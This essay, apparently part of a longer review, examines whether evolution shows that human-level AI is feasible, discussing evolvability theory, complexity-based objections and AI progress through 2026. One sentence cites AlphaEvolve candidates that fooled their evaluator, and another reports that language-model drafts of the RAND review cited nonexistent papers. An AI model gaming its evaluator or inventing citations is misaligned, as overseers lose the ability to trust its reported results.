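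Parity is easy for a learner that sees individual conditions with their correct answers. Each example gives one equation about which features count, and slightly more than 100 random examples are usually enough to solve for all 100 unknowns. Evolution cannot do this because selection responds only to overall performance, not to which answers were wrong. Turing had noticed the same weakness in teaching by rewards and punishments alone.

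Vitaly Feldman's *Evolvability from Learning Algorithms*, presented in 2008, showed that what can evolve in Valiant's model is exactly what an efficient learner can learn using correlational statistical queries. In such a query, the learner proposes a function and receives an estimate of how well it correlates with the ideal function. Half of the proof is straightforward, since a learner can imitate evolution by querying the fitness of each mutant. Feldman's main achievement was to prove the other half by designing mutations that make selection carry out the steps of any such learner.

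An efficient learner therefore exists for everything that can evolve in the model, and parity shows that learners with access to individual answers can do more. This is the nearest thing to a mathematical proof of the engineering premise, but it has several limits:

- The learner may simply be an imitation of evolution, in which case engineers save nothing.
- "Efficient" can still mean unaffordable. If a method takes n^5 steps and n is a million, it takes 10^30 steps.
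- The learner needs somebody or something to score its proposals, and nobody has a scoring rule for a mind.
- The theorem covers classes of functions that evolution reaches reliably. If human intelligence was a lucky find, it may not belong to any useful class of that kind.

Valiant's basic model also has no sexual reproduction or arms races, and its organisms are far simpler than animals. The results depend heavily on what evolution has to achieve. Feldman proved that if evolution must succeed under every possible mix of conditions, it cannot reliably evolve even weighted votes, in which each feature counts for or against a response. A simple artificial neuron computes this kind of function. Real organisms only had to succeed in the environments they lived in.

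### Peaks that nothing can reach

Artem Kaznatcheev's *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (*Genetics*, 2019) challenged an assumption biologists often make, that a population will soon climb to a local fitness peak, a genotype that no single mutation can improve. He described landscapes with a single peak and a short uphill route to it from every starting point, on which selection can still take an exponentially long route. If a standard conjecture about computation is true, there are also more rugged landscapes on which no evolutionary process can reach even a local peak in a reasonable time.

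This barely weakens the evolutionary argument, which does not require the human brain to be at any peak. A search can produce something very good long before it runs out of possible improvements. The conjecture also applies to any efficient algorithm, so it gives no reason to think evolution can find solutions that engineers cannot. If the landscape around intelligence is hard in Kaznatcheev's sense, human brains probably still have room for improvement. Nobody knows how common such landscapes are in nature.

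### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to prove that engineers cannot feasibly create human-like AI by learning from data. They imagined an engineer working under ideal conditions, with error-free samples of human behaviour. Each sample pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The engineer must find a program of limited length that chooses human-like behaviour noticeably more often than chance would.

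The proof connects this task to the problem of telling whether a short program predicts some data perfectly or no short program predicts them better than chance. This problem is NP-hard, which means an efficient method for it would give efficient methods for thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have none. Van Rooij and colleagues argued that an efficient way to learn human-like behaviour would give an efficient method for this problem. They concluded that the resources needed for learning would become astronomical as situations grew more complex, and that any AI built in the near future would be at best a "decoy".

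Michael Guerzhoy replied later that year in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. He objected that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the distribution of the data. The proof allows the pairs of situations and behaviours to come from practically any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including artificial puzzles that look nothing like human behaviour. To repair it, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely, show that such data are still hard to learn from, and account for the built-in tendencies of particular learning systems, which may suit human data better than artificial puzzles.

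Guerzhoy's objection is decisive against the theorem as a claim about human behaviour. A problem can be NP-hard because of its worst cases even when many practical cases are manageable. For example, finding the shortest tour through a set of points is NP-hard, but in 2006 researchers found the provably shortest tour through 85,900 locations on a computer chip.

Evolution's single success cannot refute a worst-case theorem, because such a theorem allows any number of easy cases, and evolution might have met one of them or been lucky. But anyone who concludes from the theorem that no feasible search can find a program with human abilities has to explain how natural selection found one. If they attribute it to luck, they are denying the non-hardness premise, and the theorem is not evidence against that premise. If evolution exploited some regularity that makes intelligence easier to find, engineers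 may be able to exploit it too.

Evolution also had an easier task than the imagined engineer, because there were no humans whose behaviour it had to match. It produced a creature with general intelligence, whose behaviour became the standard for "human-like". Matching one particular mind could be much harder than finding some mind of equal ability, and the evolutionary argument requires only that the second be possible.

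### Do organisms do something that algorithms cannot?

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman raised a more fundamental objection in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). They argued that general intelligence depends on noticing new affordances, meaning the opportunities and obstacles that things present to an agent with goals. An engine block belongs in a car, but it can also hold down papers or crack a coconut. Nobody can list all its possible uses in advance or deduce one use from another.

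They argued that an algorithm works with symbols and rules fixed beforehand, so it cannot discover possibilities outside that framework. Organisms can, because they constantly maintain themselves and therefore have goals of their own, which make some things useful and others dangerous. They concluded that AI research cannot achieve general intelligence as long as it relies on algorithms, and that the evolution of organisms is not an algorithmic process either. If they are right, the evolutionary-algorithm version of the argument fails however fast computers become.

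Their premise about lists is plausible, but their conclusion does not follow from it. A fixed set of symbols does not imply a fixed set of ideas, since 26 letters are enough to write books that nobody has imagined. Programs also use things in ways that nobody listed. In the Avida population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, 22 of the 35 instructions needed for EQU were also needed for simpler functions, and nobody had planned that reuse. The AlphaEvolve candidates that fooled their evaluator similarly exploited an opportunity that its designers had missed.

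Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could answer that these discoveries stayed within a formal system and served goals that people had set. The point about goals is fair, but the point about formal systems may also apply to people, whose bodies have a limited set of possible movements. A new use for an engine block is a new combination of those movements. The important question is whether the system can find valuable combinations that nobody described to it.

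Simulation poses another difficulty for their view. If the physics of a body and its surroundings can be computed closely enough, a simulated animal could crack a simulated coconut with an engine block even though no programmer had listed that use. To rule this out, they would need to identify something in organisms that no computation can approximate well enough, and the lack of a complete list of uses does not do that. A simulation that detailed might need far more computing power than anyone will ever have, but that would make it impractical rather than impossible in principle.

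Even if they are right, Chalmers's reply to Bringsjord applies, and engineers might learn to use the same natural process in a new kind of machine. But that machine might have to be much more like a living thing, which maintains itself, and Bostrom listed self-repair among the abilities that engineers could not reproduce.

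## 2020 to 2026: What AI trained on human data shows about the argument

While researchers argued about what artificial evolution could achieve, AI companies produced much more capable systems by training large neural networks on human-written text. In 2020 OpenAI's language model GPT-3 answered about 44% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. By 2024 several models scored above 86%, close to human experts' score of about 90%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the research organisation RAND.

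### How close AI has come

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes four separate checks, all completed without errors. Alpöge had guided Claude for months. By contrast, most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

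OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that the model can work independently for 12 hours if it needs to succeed only half the time, but for only 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80% of the time.

The same systems still fail at some things that most people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

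Part of that fall is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The researchers also built the test from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so it targets weaknesses rather than fairly sampling everyday tasks. But these weaknesses matter when a system works alone. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months.

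Chalmers defined the human level by the average person, who cannot do research mathematics or a day's work as a programmer. By that standard, there is a good case that AI has reached the human level or come very close. Someone who gives more weight to reliable vision and practical judgement could still disagree. Either way, AI has come this far sooner than Chalmers expected.

Shulman and Bostrom's stricter definition requires AI to match people in virtually all cognitive domains of interest, and AI had not met it by December 2026. Visual perception, an important domain, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test. Astra also scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office-style work.

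### Who says it has arrived

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, introduced Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, overlaps in meaning with human-level AI but has no agreed definition. Brockman later said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test.

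吴 (2026) reports in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an extremely vague term shortly before the launch. ARC Prize, an organisation that tests how well AI learns unfamiliar tasks, called Astra an important advance but did not claim that it was AGI. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, the education writer Bauschard (2026) settled on "proto-AGI" because the public evidence did not show robust human-level intelligence across the full range of real life.

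People who define AGI differently can disagree about whether a machine qualifies even when they agree on everything it can do. The current disagreement therefore does not show that AGI has not arrived, although Huxiu argues that it does because a real arrival would end the dispute. A claim about human-level AI needs a stated definition, which Chalmers gave for his claim and Shulman and Bostrom gave for theirs.

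### How engineers made these systems

Engineers made these systems by gradient descent, not by rerunning evolution. They began with a neural network whose connection strengths were random numbers and had it predict the next fragment of text in a huge collection of human writing. After each batch of predictions, the training program measured the error, calculated how a small change to each number would affect it, and moved every number slightly in the direction that reduced the error.

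Gradient descent uses much more information per trial than blind search. Backpropagation calculates the effect of changing each number in the network, using roughly as much computation as running the network three times. A search that tested a change to each number separately would need a trillion runs for a network with a trillion numbers. The text also supplies the right answer for every fragment. If there are 100,000 possible fragments, learning which one came next can provide up to about 17 bits of information, whereas a pass or fail result on a whole task provides at most one. Human text therefore serves as the kind of second channel Turing wanted for his child machine.

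*On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden, 2025) compares gradient descent with a single round of selection. The random starting numbers supply the variation, and training strengthens the useful patterns and weakens the rest. Unlike evolution, this kind of training does not keep producing new variation on top of what it has already built. The comparison is helpful but loose, because nothing in natural selection calculates in advance which mutations will help.

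After this stage, engineers use reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This is trial and error, as in evolution, but it starts from a model that has already absorbed a great deal of human knowledge. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each with 50 options, only one of them right. Random choices would succeed about once in 10^34 attempts, while a model that had learned from text to choose correctly 80% of the time at each step would succeed about once in 87.

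Researchers also tried many network designs and training methods and kept the ones that worked. This trial and error resembles the way Turing proposed to find a good child machine.

### What their success says about each premise

The success of these systems is direct evidence for the engineering premise, which holds that what was not hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers. In 2012 a defender of that premise had to argue from abilities that engineers had already matched, such as flight and sonar. By late 2026 engineers had built systems that matched or surpassed most people at mathematics, programming and many other kinds of mental work. The evidence is incomplete under the stricter definition, because the remaining gaps could be much harder to close than the earlier ones.

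The same success makes the evolutionary argument less necessary, as Shulman and Bostrom had warned, because a working machine is the best reason to be confident in what engineers can build. It also does not prove that the original reasoning was good, since bad reasoning, such as astrology, could have led to the same prediction.

The compute premise remains untested because nobody has run a search on the scale of natural selection. Engineers used a tiny fraction of the computation in Cotra's estimate for evolution, and their success is no evidence that a method requiring far more computation would work or that anyone could afford to run it.

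The most interesting case is the non-hardness premise, that evolving human intelligence did not need extraordinary luck. A selection effect weakens evolution's success as evidence, but it does not affect engineers' success, because people would still be here to notice if engineers had failed. Engineers' success is therefore real evidence of something, and Bayes' rule shows how strongly it bears on whether evolution needed luck.

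Let S be the engineers' success. The odds that evolution was not lucky change as follows:

odds after = odds before × (probability of S if evolution was not lucky ÷ probability of S if it was)

The numbers in the table are illustrative. They apply to someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that evolution was lucky.

| Chance that engineers succeed if evolution was not lucky | Chance that engineers succeed if evolution was lucky | Probability afterwards that evolution was not lucky |
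|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 53% |
| 90% | 45% | 67% |
| 90% | 1% | 99% |

If engineers would succeed almost as often whether or not evolution was lucky, their success is weak evidence that it was not. In the top row, their success raises the probability that evolution was not lucky by only three percentage points. Someone who started at 10% would end at about 11%.

The actual situation is probably closest to the top row, because engineers trained their systems on human writing, which exists on Earth whether intelligence evolves on one living planet in ten or one in a trillion trillion. The systems learned language from that writing, so their success is almost no evidence about whether language, the leading candidate for a lucky last step, was hard to evolve.

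The simplicity of the training method is a reason to move slightly towards the middle row. Predicting text by gradient descent is fairly simple for how much it produces, which is somewhat less surprising if we live in Shulman and Bostrom's world of non-hard intelligence, where there are many simple algorithms for intelligence. But a simple method may be enough because the text is so rich, and in that case its success is little evidence about what a search could find without any text.

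### The objection that AI borrowed its intelligence

Critics say that these systems depend on intelligence that evolution and culture had already produced. In the Needle problem, a program given the target string can print it at once, however hard the string was to find. Human text contains a vast number of examples of what minds do, though it does not completely describe a mind. On this view, the success of language models shows that intelligence is easy to copy, but not how hard it is to discover.

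Two AI researchers contrasted language models with animals in 2025 interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that language models learn to imitate what people would say, whereas animals learn from what happens when they act. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that AI companies were building "ghosts" rather than animals, because their systems come from imitating human documents. He described training on text as a crude substitute for evolution. A newborn zebra can run within minutes because evolution has built so much into it, and training on text gives a model a similar head start.

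Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can borrow heavily from human work and still go far beyond it. The proof adapts a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov had used on a simpler version of the problem. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument drew on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Claude did not have to invent any of that, but it could not have copied the proof, because no human text contained one.

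If AI depends on human text, it should be weakest at tasks people write about least. Kelly and colleagues' results fit that prediction. People rarely write down how many mugs in front of them are steaming, because anyone present can see. Extra reasoning time also reduced visual errors far less than errors on text and symbols. Natural selection shaped vision for hundreds of millions of years before writing existed, and much of what it produced may never have been written down. Other explanations are possible, such as the way models convert pictures into data.

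Dependence on text could also become a practical limit. The RAND review cites an estimate that language models will use up the stock of high-quality public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Developers can train on text and problems that other models generate, but the review leaves open whether such material can fully replace human writing.

### Does borrowing matter?

The problem-difficulty version of the argument allows any method, so engineers don't have to start from nothing. They can use human writing, just as the Wright brothers could study birds. This fully answers the objection that intelligence borrowed from humans doesn't count towards the conclusion.

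However, if engineers succeed by copying what people do, their method resembles the one in Chalmers's emulation argument, which relied on the existence of brains rather than on how they evolved. Training on text is not emulation, because it copies what brains produce instead of their structure. But it would work just as well on a planet where intelligence had arisen by a freak accident. The conclusion of the evolutionary argument can therefore be true mainly for a reason that the argument does not mention.

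People's intelligence also depends on what they learn from others. A mathematician who grew up without language, teachers or books would not prove theorems, yet nobody concludes that mathematicians only seem intelligent. Requiring a machine to discover everything from scratch asks more of it than any individual person can do. Humanity as a whole did start from scratch, though, since the first people who spoke and counted had nobody to learn from. A test closer to that history would be whether a population of machines with no human text could develop a language and then a body of knowledge.

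Astra shows part of the necessary ability. ARC Prize tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments where it had to work out the rules and goals without instructions. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. It also invented its own notations while exploring, but according to Huxiu, it discarded them after use instead of carrying them over to other tasks. Mussini thought that improving on inherited techniques sets people apart from other animals, and a system that discards its inventions cannot do this alone.

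### Systems that learned without human examples

Some systems have become very capable without learning from people. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) started with the rules of Go and random play, and studied no human games. After playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days, it won 100 games to none against the earlier program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. That program had learned partly from human games, so human examples were unnecessary in this case and apparently a disadvantage.

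AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that engineers can sometimes do without human data. It is much weaker evidence about general intelligence because Go, unlike most of life, can be simulated perfectly from its rules with very little computation and always ends with a clear winner. Toffoli's difficulty of finding the right tests therefore hardly arises. People had also invented the game and designed the learning system.

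DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025, falls between AlphaGo Zero and ordinary language models. DeepSeek took a model that had learned from human text and improved it by reinforcement learning, without giving it any worked solutions at that stage. Its accuracy on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. Most of the improvement therefore came from trial and error, which had a useful starting point only because the model had already learned from human text.

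These cases weaken the claim that AI can only repeat what people have written. They do not show that a search without human data would find broad intelligence, so a defender cannot use them as evidence for the non-hardness premise. To provide that evidence, engineers would have to produce a broadly capable system from an environment that contained no products of human intelligence, without building the answer into it.

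### How people use the argument now

The RAND review is an example of how the argument is now used. It discusses the argument in an appendix, under alternatives to the main forecasting methods, to show that even a widely cited case for feasibility needs careful analysis. It adopts Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that observation selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument", but does not use the argument to estimate when human-level AI will arrive. Three language models wrote most of the review's first draft, which people then checked and corrected. Some citations in the drafts were to papers that did not exist.

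The review relies mainly on other evidence for dates. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task. Between 2020 and early 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their median date for AGI from about 2070 to about 2033, though their definition of AGI is easier to meet than the survey's. Neither result depends on an assumption about evolution.

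The argument could also contribute to another method in the review, which the researcher Tom Davidson developed in 2021. It treats each year of AI research as a trial and estimates the chance of success from the number of failures so far. If the chance in the first year was p, and n years have passed without success, the chance in the next year is 1/(1/p + n). After 70 years without success, a first-year chance of one in 300 gives about a 5% chance of success within the next 20 years, while one in 100 gives about 11%. Evidence that intelligence is not extremely hard to find is a reason to choose a higher first-year chance. The effect is modest, though, and what AI can already do is much stronger evidence.

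Some arguments that current AI is on the wrong path also draw on evolution. Erden points out that a neural network tends to lose what it has already learned when it trains on a new task. Organisms largely avoid the equivalent problem because their genes control development in separate modules. For example, a change in gene regulation can make a fruit fly grow a fairly complete eye on its wing, without the eye having to evolve again from scratch. Erden concludes that AI designers should build similarly modular systems. This argument uses evolution as a source of design ideas, and its value depends on whether the resulting systems work better.

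The RAND review identifies a central disagreement over whether developers can reach AGI by scaling up existing methods or will need new ones. The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks they will need new ones, because he believes language models can't model the world and plan. The evolutionary argument cannot settle this dispute, since it doesn't specify a method. But it gives someone who agrees with LeCun a reason to expect that another route exists, even if language models never reach the human level in every domain.
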